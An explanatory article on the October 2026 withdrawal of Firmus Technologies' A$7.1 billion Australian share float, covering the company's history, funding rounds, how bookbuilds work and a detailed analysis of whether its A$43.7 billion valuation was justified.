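# The withdrawn Australian share offering of Firmus, October 2026

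## What Firmus does and how a share float works

Firmus Technologies is an Australian company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence to technology companies such as Meta and OpenAI. It buys chips from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, and installs them in data centres. On 9 October 2026, two weeks before its planned debut on the Australian Securities Exchange (ASX), Firmus withdrew its initial public offering (IPO, or float), which is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The offering was for about A$7.1 billion (US$5 billion) of shares and would have valued the whole company at A$43.7 billion. Only about 15 companies on the exchange were worth more, according to The Queenslander's *Hero to zero* (2026).

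Firmus blamed volatile markets for the withdrawal. Critics instead blamed the price, the difficulty of building and paying for its sites, and how its bankers ran the sale. Firmus gives some amounts in Australian dollars and others in US dollars. A$1 was worth about US$0.70 at the time of the offer.

### From bitcoin to AI

Oliver Curtis, his cousin Tim Rosenfield and his brother-in-law Jonathan Levee founded Firmus in 2019. None of them had an engineering background, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *From Jail to the C-Suite* (2026). Curtis had been an investment banker, Rosenfield had run a lingerie company and Levee had some middle-management experience in the resources industry. A court convicted Curtis of insider trading in 2016, and he served 12 months in prison. By 2026 he and Rosenfield were co-chief executives, and Curtis owned 13.3% of the company.

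Their first business was bitcoin. Bitcoin miners run computers around the clock to earn newly issued bitcoin, and the machines use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Firmus developed a way to cool them by submerging the servers in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Rosenfield told Intelligent Data Centres, a trade magazine, that the founders soon saw uses for the method outside cryptocurrency.

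Firmus had begun moving to AI by early 2022 and had a working AI business a year later, earlier than some published accounts suggest. Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) puts the change in 2024, and Joshi (2026) puts it in 2025. But *Firmus Supercloud sets a new standard for sustainable cloud computing* (2022), a March 2022 announcement by Canonical, the software company behind the Ubuntu operating system, says Firmus was already testing a public cloud service in Tasmania, with Nvidia chips for AI work. STT GDC's *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres and Firmus Technologies Forge Partnership* (2023) records that the Singaporean data-centre operator took a stake in a joint venture to rent out Nvidia chips the next year. The timeline in Firmus' *Founded to rethink how AI infrastructure is built, deployed and run* shows that service going live in Singapore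 in 2023. The later dates fit a change of scale. In 2025 Firmus announced Project Southgate, first as a Tasmanian campus for 36,000 Nvidia chips and then as a national programme of up to 1.6 gigawatts by 2028.

### What the cooling is supposed to do

For years cooling was the company's main selling point. Data-centre operators measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy a building consumes divided by the energy that reaches the computers. The global average is about 1.5, and Firmus told The Sydney Morning Herald to expect 1.1 or less at its new sites. At a PUE of 1.1, a building with 100 megawatts (MW) of computers would need 10 MW of overhead instead of the average 50 MW, cutting the total power bill by about 27%.

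Firmus has made larger claims than that. Its website long quoted a PUE of 1.03, which a spokesperson told The Sydney Morning Herald was a single measurement from a 2021 installation in Tasmania. In Firmus' *SMC Chairman Ted Pretty* (2024), the chairman said that Nvidia systems in Singapore used 48% less energy than the same systems in older facilities. By late 2025 Firmus was claiming up to 60% less energy and about half the building cost, according to w.media's *Firmus raises further AUD 500m for expand AI factories nationally* (2025).

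Lower overhead alone cannot produce savings of 48% or 60%. A fall in PUE from 1.5 to 1.03 cuts total consumption by 31%, and the rest has to come from the servers. STT GDC's 2023 announcement put that further gain at up to 30%. If that means the servers use 30% less power, the combined saving is about 52%. A 48% saving is therefore conceivable, but 60% would be hard to reach, at least compared with an average building.

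Firmus bases its claim of lower building costs on modular design. It calls its data centres "AI factories" and assembles them from repeated units, originally 1 MW each, under the name HyperCube. In principle, building the same unit many times makes construction faster and cheaper. No outside party has published a measurement of the saving.

The best independent assessment is mixed. In *Firmus / Sustainable Metal Cloud (SMC)*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel, who tested the service for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, considered most of the company's experience with immersion baths "misguided, and now wasted", but counted its engineers among the few in the industry who can keep the newer liquid-cooled systems running well. They also found that its business model mirrors that of other large Nvidia clouds. On that reading, Firmus is a competent member of a growing class of companies, with the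 prospect of cheap Tasmanian power, and its cooling baths matter much less than its early publicity suggested.

### How a neocloud earns its money

Firmus is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips in data centres. Older cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell many other services. According to *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026), the company signs a customer, orders Nvidia systems against the contract, installs them in a hall it owns or leases, and then rents the computing to the customer for several years.

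In March 2026, Firmus announced a contract worth several billion dollars for about 18,400 Nvidia chips in Melbourne. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed AI Startup Firmus Signs New Contract Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Firmus did not name the customer. Firmus has 42 MW of capacity in Melbourne, in a building owned by CDC Data Centres, and that capacity serves Meta. Dina's *Firmus seeks $5bn in its ASX float at a $10.5bn value* (2026) reported that OpenAI signed a multi-year contract in September for computing at two Malaysian sites. Those sites were not yet running. Firmus was operating only in Melbourne and, on a smaller scale, in Singapore, with about 46 MW between them, and had some 865 MW under construction or planned.

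The contracts are take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. A customer that reserves 10 MW for five years and uses half of it still owes the full rent. This is valuable to a young company because a lender can treat a promise from Meta almost as it would treat a long lease to a good tenant. But the contracts don't protect Firmus if the chips are late, because a customer will not ordinarily pay for a hall that does not yet work.

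Sean observes that Firmus collects its margin last, after Nvidia, the landlords and the builders have been paid, because it has to find cash for chips before the customers who signed for them start paying. Each new contract therefore increases the company's need for outside money. Some of that money can be borrowed. In February 2026, funds managed by the American investment firm Blackstone led a US$10 billion loan facility for Firmus, according to Allens (2026), the law firm that advised Blackstone. But lenders generally want shareholders' money in the company to absorb losses before theirs, and a company has to sell shares to raise that money.

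### The earlier investors and what they paid

Firmus sold shares privately four times in the year before the float. Reports of such sales nearly always quote a post-money valuation, the value of all the company's shares after the new money is added. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, which is what the investors thought the company was worth before they paid. In September 2025, Firmus closed a sale of A$330 million at A$1.85 billion post-money (Firmus, 2025), so the pre-money valuation was A$1.52 billion and the new investors received 330/1,850 of the company, or about 18%.

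| Date | New money | Post-money value | Pre-money value | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A$330 million | A$1.85 billion | A$1.52 billion | Ellerston Capital, Nvidia |
| November 2025 | A$500 million | about A$6 billion | about A$5.5 billion | none |
| April 2026 | US$505 million | US$5.5 billion (about A$7.9 billion) | about US$5 billion | Coatue, Nvidia |
| August 2026 | US$2 billion | above US$10.5 billion (about A$15 billion) | above US$8.5 billion | Coatue, Nvidia, Blackstone, Jane Street |

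Firmus' valuation rose most steeply early on. *Capital Raise to Expand Project Southgate Nationally* (Firmus, 2025) appeared two months after the September sale, and in that time the value of the existing business had almost tripled, from A$1.85 billion to about A$5.5 billion, with the Tasmanian campus still unbuilt. The later rises were smaller than the headline figures suggest, because those figures include the cash raised. The post-money valuation nearly doubled between the sale announced in April (Firmus, 2026) and the one announced on 7 August (Firmus, 2026), but US$2 billion of the US$5 billion increase was the new investors' cash. If Firmus issued no other shares in between, a shareholder from April had gained about 55%. The A$43.7 billion valuation in the October offer also includes the new money.

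Coatue is a New York investment firm and Jane Street is a trading company. The Australian investors included Regal Partners, Wilson Asset Management, the pension fund UniSuper and the industrial company Maas Group, which supplies Firmus and held 3.2%. Nvidia's investment influenced other buyers the most, but it is weaker evidence of Firmus's prospects than it seems, because Nvidia has taken stakes in dozens of AI infrastructure companies that buy its chips. As Firmus's main supplier, Nvidia can profit from selling it chips even if the shares do badly.

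In early 2026 some Australian fund managers were competing for Firmus shares while others declined, according to Letter of Intent's *Firmus frenzy*, a newsletter item on interviews with ten of them. Those who declined cited reasons including weakening claims about sustainability, a rival AI company seeking money from the same investors, and Curtis's reputation. The price in a private sale reflects the views of the few investors who buy, not those who stay away, but a float of A$7.1 billion needs many more buyers.

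### How an Australian float works

A company that wants to float first writes a prospectus, a legal document that describes the business, its finances and risks, and the terms of the sale. It lodges the prospectus with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. ASIC can halt an offer if the document is misleading or leaves out something important, but it does not vouch for the contents or judge the price. The law then normally bars the company from accepting applications for a week, so that ASIC and the market have time to read the prospectus.

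Some of the money raised in a float can go to existing owners who are selling their shares. MinterEllison (2025), the law firm that advised the materials company Advanced Innergy on its float, described a A$150 million sale made up of A$90 million in new shares and A$60 million in shares sold by existing owners. Only the A$90 million went to the company, so its pre-money value was A$90 million less than its market value of A$422 million. The company lodged its prospectus on 22 September 2025, and Advanced Innergy Holdings (2025) announced its first day of trading on 31 October.

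Banks and brokers known as joint lead managers run the sale. The four for Firmus were Bank of America, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and the Australian broker Morgans. They present the company to fund managers and collect orders in a process called a bookbuild. Early orders are usually indicative bids, which state how many shares an investor might buy and at what price but, unlike firm bids, do not commit the investor to buy. A fund that expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to ask for more than it wants, so total indicative bids can far exceed real demand.

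Some floats leave the price open until the orders are in. The Star's *A$1.6b SingPower Aussie IPO* (2005) reports that institutions could bid from A$1.29 to A$1.57 a share for the electricity-network company SP AusNet. Other companies name one price in advance. Infragreen Group's *Prospectus* offered 40 million shares at A$1.00 each, and its lead managers were also underwriters, who undertook to buy the shares that investors did not. Firmus chose a single price, A$11. A single price is easier to explain to the public, but if demand is poor, the managers have to announce a cut, and every investor learns that the others did not want the shares. With a range, the price would simply be set near the bottom.

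An invented example shows how orders determine a price. A company with 40 million existing shares wants to raise A$45 million by selling 10 million new ones at A$4.50 each. Four funds place orders.

| Fund | Most it will pay per share | Shares it wants | Total orders at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A$5.00 | 3 million | 3 million |
| B | A$4.50 | 3 million | 6 million |
| C | A$4.00 | 4 million | 10 million |
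| D | A$3.00 | 5 million | 15 million |

At A$4.50 the managers can sell only 6 million shares. The clearing price, which is the highest price at which orders cover all 10 million shares, is A$4.00. Funds A, B and C all pay A$4.00, even though A would have paid more, and the company receives A$40 million. To raise the full A$45 million, it would have to sell 15 million shares at A$3.00. The new investors would then own 27% of the company instead of the planned 20%, and the pre-money value would fall from A$180 million to A$120 million.

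Now suppose fund C's bid was only indicative, and C wants just 1 million shares when the managers ask for firm bids. Orders at A$4.00 drop to 7 million. One investor's change of mind has lowered the price that clears all 10 million shares by a quarter, to A$3.00.

If the book clears, the managers allocate the shares. They need not do so in proportion to the orders, and often favour funds they expect to keep the shares. Investors then pay, the company issues the shares and trading begins. The ASX decides separately whether to admit the company, and considers, among other things, whether the directors and chief executive are of "good fame and character". Until the company issues the shares, its board can still call off the sale if it dislikes the price that the orders will support.

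## From the first plans to the withdrawal on 9 October

### From US$2 billion to US$5 billion

Firmus spent more than a year preparing to float. In June 2025, w.media's *AI infrastructure builder Firmus raises $280m in preparation for 2026 ASX listing* reported that the company aimed to list in 2026 and had raised A$280 million from institutions and wealthy individuals, partly to build its Tasmanian data centre.

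In March 2026, Firmus was planning to raise US$2 billion (A$3 billion) between April and June at a valuation of US$4 billion, according to Caproasia's *Singapore-Based Australia AI Infrastructure Startup Firmus Technologies Plans Australia IPO in 2026* (2026). In early April the four banks were reportedly introducing the company to investors in a non-deal roadshow, a round of meetings held before any shares are on offer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By 7 May, meetings were under way across the Asia-Pacific, according to Colquhoun's *ASX prepares for A$12bn Firmus Technologies IPO* (2026). The A$12 billion in that title must be a valuation of the whole company, since Firmus was seeking only about a quarter of that in cash.

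Firmus did not list in June. Capital Brief's *Firmus float falters as AI-driven IPO boom envelops Wall Street* reported that the expected date had moved to September and that early investors were resigned to the risk of a further delay. Firmus may not have missed a deadline, however. Shaun Weick, a portfolio manager at Wilson Asset Management, told Capital Brief that neither the company nor its banks had ever set a firm date, and described the earlier meetings as "investor education". Wilson owned Firmus shares, so he had a reason to play down the delay, but three people close to the company also said that nothing had been confirmed.

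The planned float grew during the wait. In June Firmus committed to a 360 MW site on the Indonesian island of Batam, and the August share sale and the OpenAI contract followed. By 14 September, Dina reported, the company wanted to raise up to US$5 billion from the float, but it had not yet announced a price or a listing date.

Reports in September paired the US$5 billion with a valuation above US$10.5 billion. That valuation came from the August private sale, and the eventual float price was far higher. The table shows what new investors would have received under each plan, assuming that the valuations reported from March to September did not include the money from the float.

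| Plan | Money sought | Value before the new money | New investors' stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | US$2 billion | US$4 billion | 33% |
| April 2026 | US$2 billion | US$5.5 billion | 27% |
| September 2026 | US$5 billion | US$10.5 billion | 32% |
| October 2026 | US$5 billion | US$25.6 billion | 16% |

Until September, a buyer could have expected the float to cover roughly a third of the company. The October terms offered half that stake for the same US$5 billion.

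### The final terms

Murdoch (2026), in *Australia’s Firmus prices shares to raise $5 billion, term sheet shows*, reported the terms for Reuters on Thursday 1 October. Firmus would sell shares at A$11 each to raise A$7.1 billion. The managers would take orders from Tuesday 6 October to Friday 9 October, and trading would begin on 23 October. Australian companies typically fix the price before the formal bookbuild, after consulting investors at roadshow meetings. The managers therefore had about two weeks of meetings to learn what funds would pay before settling on A$11.

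At A$11 a share, a market value of A$43.7 billion means about 3.97 billion shares in total. Raising A$7.1 billion would have meant selling about 645 million of them, or 16% of the company. The other 3.33 billion shares would have been worth A$36.6 billion.

If all the shares on sale were new, A$36.6 billion was also the pre-money valuation, about 2.4 times the roughly A$15 billion at which investors had bought two months earlier, in August. Murdoch and Chen (2026), in *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO*, described the new valuation as nearly triple the August one, but that comparison includes the money to be raised in the float.

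Firmus planned to spend about A$4.4 billion of the proceeds, or 62%, on servers and their deployment in Tasmania and Southeast Asia, according to Information Age. *Firmus IPO Officially Shelved* (2026), an article on the Australian investment site The Bull, names Batam as the main destination for the chips. The full A$7.1 billion would have paid for about a tenth of the building plan, which Information Age puts at US$51 billion. Firmus expected to borrow most of the rest.

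The Bull's *Firmus IPO (ASX: AIF) Locks In Shares At A$11* (2026) pointed out that Firmus, valued at A$43.7 billion, would have qualified for fast entry into the S&P/ASX 200 and S&P/ASX 100 indices. Funds that track those indices would then have had to buy the shares, whatever their managers thought of the price. Investors who bought at A$11 in the float could therefore count on these funds to buy soon after the listing.

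### Why some reports give US$5.5 billion

The basic offer was for US$5 billion, and an over-allotment option, often called a greenshoe, could have raised the total to US$5.5 billion.

Such an option lets the managers sell more shares than the company is initially issuing. Here the extra 10% would have come to about 65 million shares, which managers normally borrow from an existing shareholder. If the price had risen after the listing, Firmus would have issued another 65 million shares at the offer price, which the managers would have used to repay the loan, and Firmus would have received the full US$5.5 billion. If the price had fallen below A$11, the managers would have bought the 65 million shares on the market instead, supporting the price, and Firmus would have received only the basic US$5 billion.

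### What the existing investors were to get

According to The Bull, about half of the shares in the offer were to go to existing investors who wanted to add to their holdings. Like other buyers, they would have paid Firmus for the shares. Investors often buy more shares in this way to keep their percentage of a company from shrinking. A shareholder who had 10% of Firmus before the float and bought nothing in the offer would have had 8.4% afterwards. To stay at 10%, that shareholder would have needed to buy a tenth of the offer.

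The Bull also reported that many outside investors felt they were being asked to pay a premium mainly so that existing shareholders could sell. Up to 58% of the existing shares would have been free to trade from the first day, which supports that complaint, although reserving half the offer for existing investors does not. In many floats, the earlier owners agree not to sell for some months, so that a rush of shares does not push the price down. At Firmus, the 58% came to about 1.9 billion shares, worth A$21 billion at the offer price, or three times the whole offer. Many of their owners had paid far less than A$11. Investors in the August share sale had paid around A$4.50, if the number of shares did not change afterwards.

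Reserving half the offer also makes the early orders harder to interpret. Existing shareholders benefit from a high float price because it raises the value of the shares they already own, so a large order from one of them is weaker evidence that A$11 was a fair price than the same order from a fund with no stake. Outsiders could have bought about A$3.5 billion of shares, roughly 8% of the company.

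### Australia's second-largest float

Reports of the float routinely called it the second-largest in Australian history, which is correct by money raised, without adjusting for inflation. Murdoch took the ranking from the financial data company Dealogic, in whose records only the 1997 sale of shares in the telephone company Telstra was larger, at US$10 billion. The next largest was the government's 2014 sale of the health insurer Medibank Private, which raised about A$5.7 billion. Australian consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since then, so the Medibank sale would come to more than A$7.5 billion in 2026 money, and Firmus would have ranked third at best after adjusting for inflation.

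The Bull used a different measure, market value, when it described Firmus as the most highly valued Australian debut in nearly three decades. Market value counts all of a company's shares, including those not for sale. A company worth A$7.1 billion that sold all its shares would match Firmus on money raised but have less than a sixth of its market value.

According to the Dealogic figures, the float would also have been the world's fourth-largest in 2026 up to that point, behind those of the rocket company SpaceX, the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT and the American AI-chip company Cerebras.

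### The last week

When the price became public on Thursday 1 October, the managers were already telling investors that indicative orders exceeded the size of the offer, a claim that was later questioned. By early Tuesday 6 October, Firmus had moved the close of the order book forward from Friday to Thursday. The Bull attributed the change to strong bids and said such an early close was rare in Australia.

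The formal bookbuild was only due to open that Tuesday, so most of those bids must have come from the earlier meetings. Closing a book early can push undecided funds to commit, but here it also left the managers three days instead of four to turn indicative bids into firm ones or find other buyers.

The same day, Greg Boorer, the founder of CDC Data Centres, disclosed that his company and Firmus had abandoned their partnership to build AI data centres around Australia because the two sides were "misaligned". Curtis told the news site Startup Daily that they had agreed earlier in the year not to go ahead. By his account, the break was months old, but it became public just as investors had to decide whether to place firm orders. Information Age dates the float's troubles from this disclosure. The timing fits, but it cannot show how many of the earlier bids would have become firm orders without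 it.

By Wednesday night, after a poor response from investors, the team running the offer was considering cutting the price from A$11 a share to A$9. On Thursday *The Australian* and *The Australian Financial Review* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the bankers had tried to rescue the listing at about A$8.25. Shares in Maas Group, Firmus's supplier and part-owner, fell by more than a fifth that day. The order book closed with no confirmed price, and Firmus never announced a revised one.

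A lower price would have meant either less money for Firmus or a larger stake sold.

| Price per share | Market value, same number of shares | Money raised, same number of shares | Stake sold to raise the full A$7.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$11.00 | A$43.7 billion | A$7.1 billion | 16% |
| A$9.00 | A$35.8 billion | A$5.8 billion | 19% |
| A$8.25 | A$32.8 billion | A$5.3 billion | 21% |

With the number of shares unchanged, the offer at A$8.25 would still have covered the A$4.4 billion for servers and deployment, but it would have left A$0.9 billion for everything else instead of A$2.7 billion. The alternative was to sell 21% of the company, which was less than the plans reported up to September had implied. Neither option looks ruinous on these figures, provided investors would have paid A$8.25.

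### The board's reason

Firmus announced the withdrawal on the morning of Friday 9 October. In a statement quoted by The Queenslander, the board said it had considered "recent market volatility and prevailing market conditions" and decided that the terms then available for a sale did not reflect the company's strength or its prospects for long-term growth, so going ahead was not in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Many headlines gave the reason only as market volatility.

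The directors said they objected to the terms of the offer, and mentioned market volatility as part of the background. They did not claim that market conditions had made a sale impossible, and their wording implies that some version of the offer could have gone ahead. This fits the reports of a lower price, although the board did not mention a figure.

It remains unclear whether enough investors had agreed to pay A$8.25. At that price the existing shares would have been worth about A$27 billion, some 80% more than in August. If enough had agreed, the board turned down a large gain on a two-month-old valuation because it thought the company was worth still more. Otherwise, the board had too few orders to sell at that price, and its statement presented a failed sale as favourably as possible. Rob Talevski, the chief executive of the broker Webull Australia, told the news agency AAP, "Clearly,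 demand's not there." The Bull reported only that the parties had failed to find a workable solution.

Firmus had issued no new shares, so its existing owners' stakes did not change, and the company had to look elsewhere for the A$7.1 billion. It said it would seek capital from private investors and consider other options in public and private markets, leaving a later float possible. Talevski thought one could succeed at a lower valuation because investors forget quickly.

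## Whether Firmus was worth A$44 billion

At A$11 a share, Firmus would have been worth A$43.7 billion (US$30.6 billion), about 600 times its revenue for the year to June 2026. Its bankers instead asked investors to look ahead to the 2028 financial year (July 2027 to June 2028) and value the company on what it might earn once its planned data centres were running.

### The sellers' case

According to The Bull, Firmus projected earnings before interest and tax (EBIT) of US$5.75 billion by the 2028 financial year, assuming every planned site would be fully running.

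The sellers had a fair reason not to rely on the latest accounts. Revenue for the year to June 2026 was US$50.8 million, but Sean, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, notes that Firmus booked only US$1,327 of it in Australia, where it has 42 of its 46 MW. Either the Melbourne hall that serves Meta had barely begun to earn revenue by June, or Firmus recorded the income in another country. In the first case, nearly all the revenue came from about 4 MW in Singapore, at roughly US$12.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, the 911 MW that Firmus was running or planning would bring in US$11.6 billion a year. Large customers usually negotiate lower rates than small ones, so revenue could well be lower, but EBIT in the billions was not absurd for a company of the planned size.

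Meta and OpenAI had also signed take-or-pay contracts lasting several years with Firmus before it had buildings. Provided it delivered on time, Firmus was therefore much less likely to end up with empty halls than a developer that builds first and looks for tenants afterwards.

The bankers used an unusual measure called "EV+1/EBIT+2" to turn future earnings into a price. Antony Currie of Reuters Breakingviews explained the measure, as 杨 reported in *英伟达支持的Firmus取消IPO，AI数据中心融资遇冷* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Enterprise value (EV) is the market value of a company's shares plus its net debt. The bankers calculated it using the net debt they expected in 12 months, then divided it by the earnings before interest and tax (EBIT) they expected in two years. Data-centre developers borrow up to 90% of their construction costs and can start earning about a year later, so a ratio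 based on this year's debt and earnings would miss most of the business.

Morgan Stanley, one of the four joint lead managers, suggested a value of US$65–90 billion. It is unclear whether this included debt. If it did, and Firmus later borrowed US$30 billion, the shares would have been worth US$35–60 billion, and the offer would have valued them at 13% below the bottom of that range. A discount of that size is ordinary, because managers usually leave buyers in a float some prospect of a gain. If the estimate was for the shares alone, Morgan Stanley was helping to sell the company for less than half its own estimate of the company's value, which is harder to believe. It also stood to earn a fee from a successful sale, so its estimate carries less weight than one from an analyst with no part in the offer.

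### What the contracts add up to

Sources gave three different totals for the value of Firmus's contracts. The directors' letter in the annual accounts put future contracts with large technology companies at US$19.4 billion. The offer document reportedly gave US$72.8 billion. Some press reports gave A$20 billion, or about US$14 billion.

Spread over five years, US$19.4 billion is US$3.9 billion a year. That is less than the projected EBIT, even if Firmus paid nothing for chips or electricity. The sellers' case therefore needs something like the larger total.

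Sean notes that the two US dollar figures come from different documents, and the most natural explanation is that they cover different sets of sites. US$72.8 billion over 911 MW is US$80 million per megawatt, or a little over six years' rent at the apparent Singapore rate. That is about right if the offer document's figure covers every site, running or planned, for the full length of its contract. The Bull likewise described more than 900 MW as under contract. The US$19.4 billion would then cover only the customers who had signed by the time the directors wrote their letter.

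OpenAI signed in September, after the financial year had ended, but that contract probably does not explain the whole US$53.4 billion difference. Batam makes up 360 MW of the planned capacity and Tasmania 430 MW. If both are part of the 865 MW that Firmus had under construction or planned, only about 75 MW remains for the Malaysian sites where OpenAI is the customer. At US$80 million per megawatt, that is worth US$6 billion. Firmus must have signed other large contracts in the same few months, or the offer document included something that the directors had left out, such as renewal options or agreements that were not yet final. An investor would value those very differently from a binding contract. The published reports do not establish which explanation is correct.

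The A$20 billion could be an older total, or it could be the directors' US$19.4 billion, rounded up and printed with the wrong currency. That mistake is easy to make because many Australian reports write only "$".

Even the largest total, US$72.8 billion, does not support the price by itself. Firmus's building plan would cost US$51 billion, leaving US$21.8 billion over the life of the contracts, from which Firmus would still have to pay for electricity, rent, staff, interest and tax. The shares that existed before the float would have been worth US$25.6 billion at the offer price. A buyer at A$11 would therefore also have been paying for what the sites would earn after their first contracts ended, when the chips would be several years old and competing with newer ones.

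The forecast EBIT of US$5.75 billion a year adds up to US$28.75 billion over five years, which is more than the US$21.8 billion left after construction. Both figures can be right if Firmus spreads the cost of its chips and buildings over a longer period than the contracts, because EBIT deducts only each year's share of that cost, called depreciation. Buildings last for decades, but chips don't, and the period chosen for them makes a large difference. Firmus has committed to buy US$8.3 billion of chips for Batam. Depreciation on those chips would be US$1.4 billion a year over six years or US$2.1 billion a year over four, a difference equal to about 12% of the forecast annual EBIT.

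### The sceptics' case

Firmus lost US$68.2 million in the year to June 2026, more than its revenue, and expected the losses to grow. The Star's *Australia's Firmus expects $77 million first-half loss* (2026), a Reuters report, cited two people familiar with a draft prospectus who said the company would lose US$77 million in the six months to December. The Bull gave the same number in Australian dollars, which would make the loss about US$54 million. The US dollar figure is more likely to be correct, because Reuters's sources knew the draft and 杨 also gives the figure in US dollars.

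A loss of that size is small for a company seeking US$5 billion, and a business that hires and builds ahead of its income will normally lose money. The sceptics were troubled instead by how much Firmus still had to grow, since its projected EBIT for 2028 was 113 times its latest annual revenue.

The draft prospectus also contained no forecast for any period after June 2027, according to 杨. Australian law treats a forecast in a prospectus as misleading unless the company has reasonable grounds for it, so leaving out a distant and uncertain year may have been prudent. But if the final prospectus also left it out, Firmus was asking investors to pay a price that depended on 2028 earnings while its directors took no legal responsibility for predicting them.

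To earn US$5.75 billion during the 2028 financial year, Firmus would also have needed every site running by July 2027, nine months after the float. If the capacity had started up evenly over the year, the company would have earned about half as much. The forecast makes more sense as the annual rate Firmus would reach once every site was finished.

An analyst and three investors in Australia publicly objected to the offer. Lochlan Halloway, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thought it showed signs of a boom and was wary of how quickly the valuation had risen. Kirit Hara of the fund manager Merlon said the firm's investment process did not let it buy hopes and dreams. Romano Sala Tenna of Katana questioned the offer's basic arithmetic, and Joseph Koh of Blackwattle stayed out because there were too many unknowns. Four people do not represent the whole market, and a global offer could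 have succeeded without them. Their doubts carry more weight because the order book closed without a confirmed price, which suggests that larger overseas funds had not made up for the missing Australian orders.

Halloway's point about speed is the hardest for the sellers to answer. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn* that the valuation had already roughly doubled in the four months before August. The float would have multiplied it by about 2.4 in another two months, excluding the new money.

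The OpenAI contract could justify part of that second rise, although the August investors may have known that it was coming. Another part could be justified because investors pay less for private shares, which are hard to sell. If the August buyers had insisted on a generous discount of 30%, their price of about A$4.50 would correspond to A$6.40 for a publicly traded share. That would still leave another A$4.60 to explain.

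The possibility that existing shareholders would sell early gave buyers another reason to hold back. 杨 reports that they could sell up to 20% of their holdings from the first day, while The Bull gives a much higher figure of 58% of existing shares. Even 20% would have been about 670 million shares, slightly more than the whole offer.

### Thirteen times earnings, or ten

The Bull calculated that the offer price valued Firmus at roughly 13 times its projected 2028 EBIT, and put the company's debt at about A$30 billion. Those figures are consistent only if someone divided Australian dollars by US dollars. Shares worth A$43.7 billion plus A$30 billion of debt make A$73.7 billion, and dividing 73.7 by 5.75, the projected EBIT in billions of US dollars, gives 12.8. Converting the A$73.7 billion to US$51.6 billion first gives a multiple of 9.0.

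The debt figure was probably in US dollars. 杨 cites a Morningstar estimate of about US$30 billion, around six times forecast earnings. US$30 billion is 5.2 times EBIT of US$5.75 billion, while A$30 billion is only 3.7 times, so the US dollar figure is closer to six. It also fits better with a plan to spend US$51 billion, most of it borrowed.

| Shares | Debt | Enterprise value | Multiple of US$5.75 billion |
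|---|---|---|---|
| US$30.6 billion | US$21 billion (A$30 billion) | US$51.6 billion | 9.0 |
| US$30.6 billion | US$30 billion | US$60.6 billion | 10.5 |
| US$30.6 billion | US$44 billion | US$74.6 billion | 13.0 |

The last row shows that 13 may be about right after all, but for a different reason. If the whole US$51 billion plan still lay ahead, and Firmus paid for it with US$5 billion from the float, US$2 billion from the August investors and loans for the rest, it would owe US$44 billion by the time every site was running. The forecast EBIT depends on every site running, so there is a good argument for counting all the debt needed to get them running. The bankers' measure could leave some of it out, because it used the debt after one year and the earnings after two.

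Critics of the measure also complained that a company can influence it through its spending plans. Suppose Firmus announced another site that would cost US$10 billion, all of it borrowed, and earn US$1.5 billion a year. With US$30 billion of other debt, its enterprise value would rise to US$70.6 billion and its projected EBIT to US$7.25 billion. The multiple would fall from 10.5 to 9.7, making the shares look cheaper before any work on the site had begun.

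A multiple of EBIT also leaves out interest, which would be a large cost for Firmus. At 10% a year, US$30 billion of debt costs US$3 billion, more than half of the projected EBIT. After Australian company tax at 30%, shareholders would be left with about US$1.9 billion, and the offer price would be 16 times that. This is still not an extravagant price for a fast-growing company, but the calculation holds only if every site is finished.

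### The price with delays and missing sites

An investor who assumes US$30 billion of debt, and accepts 10.5 times EBIT as a fair price if Firmus meets its plan, can work out what the company is worth if it falls short.

The first consideration is delay, because money that arrives later is worth less. The discount rate determines how much less for each year of delay. A rate of 12% seems reasonable, since ten-year US government bonds, which carry almost no risk of default, were yielding as much as 5.36% that week. At 12%, earnings that arrive two years late are worth 1/1.12², or about 80%, of their value if they had arrived on time. This reduces the forecast of US$5.75 billion to US$4.58 billion.

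Firmus might also fail to build everything it plans. If it is equally likely to complete the whole plan or only half, the average outcome is 75% of the forecast, or US$4.31 billion. A smaller company would also borrow less, so the expected debt falls to US$22.5 billion.

| Case | EBIT after adjustment | Multiple at A$11 a share | Share price at 10.5 times EBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site, on time | US$5.75 billion | 10.5 | A$11.00 |
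| Even chance of half the sites, on time | US$4.31 billion | 12.3 | A$8.25 |
| Every site, two years late | US$4.58 billion | 13.2 | A$6.60 |
| Even chance of half the sites, two years late | US$3.44 billion | 15.4 | A$4.95 |

Each price in the last column is the company's value minus its debt, divided by the number of shares. If every site is two years late, the company is worth US$48.3 billion at 10.5 times EBIT. Lenders are owed US$30 billion, which leaves US$18.3 billion, or A$26.2 billion, for about 3.97 billion shares. The company's value falls by 20%, but the value of each share falls by 40% because the lenders are still owed the full amount.

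This calculation assumes that Firmus has already borrowed the money when the delay begins, for example because it has bought the chips and is waiting for a building or a power connection. If the borrowing also slipped by two years, the share price would fall only to about A$8.80.

Allowing for both the delay and the risk of missing sites, the shares are worth A$4.95, not far above what investors paid in August. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, which an optimist could reasonably change. If a finished Firmus were valued at 15.4 times EBIT, the shares would be worth A$11 even with both problems. Morgan Stanley's range, if it included debt, was 11.3 to 15.7 times EBIT, so only the top of it would justify A$11 on this basis.

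### Whether A$8.25 was cheap

The bankers' reported rescue price of A$8.25 still valued Firmus at more than twice the August figure, and each share at about 1.8 times as much. Because enterprise value includes US$30 billion of debt, the 25% cut in the share price would have lowered it only from US$60.6 billion to US$53 billion, and the multiple from 10.5 to 9.2. In the table above, A$8.25 is a fair price for an investor who expects Firmus to finish on time but gives it only an even chance of building everything. An investor who expected a two-year delay as well would still have thought it far too high.

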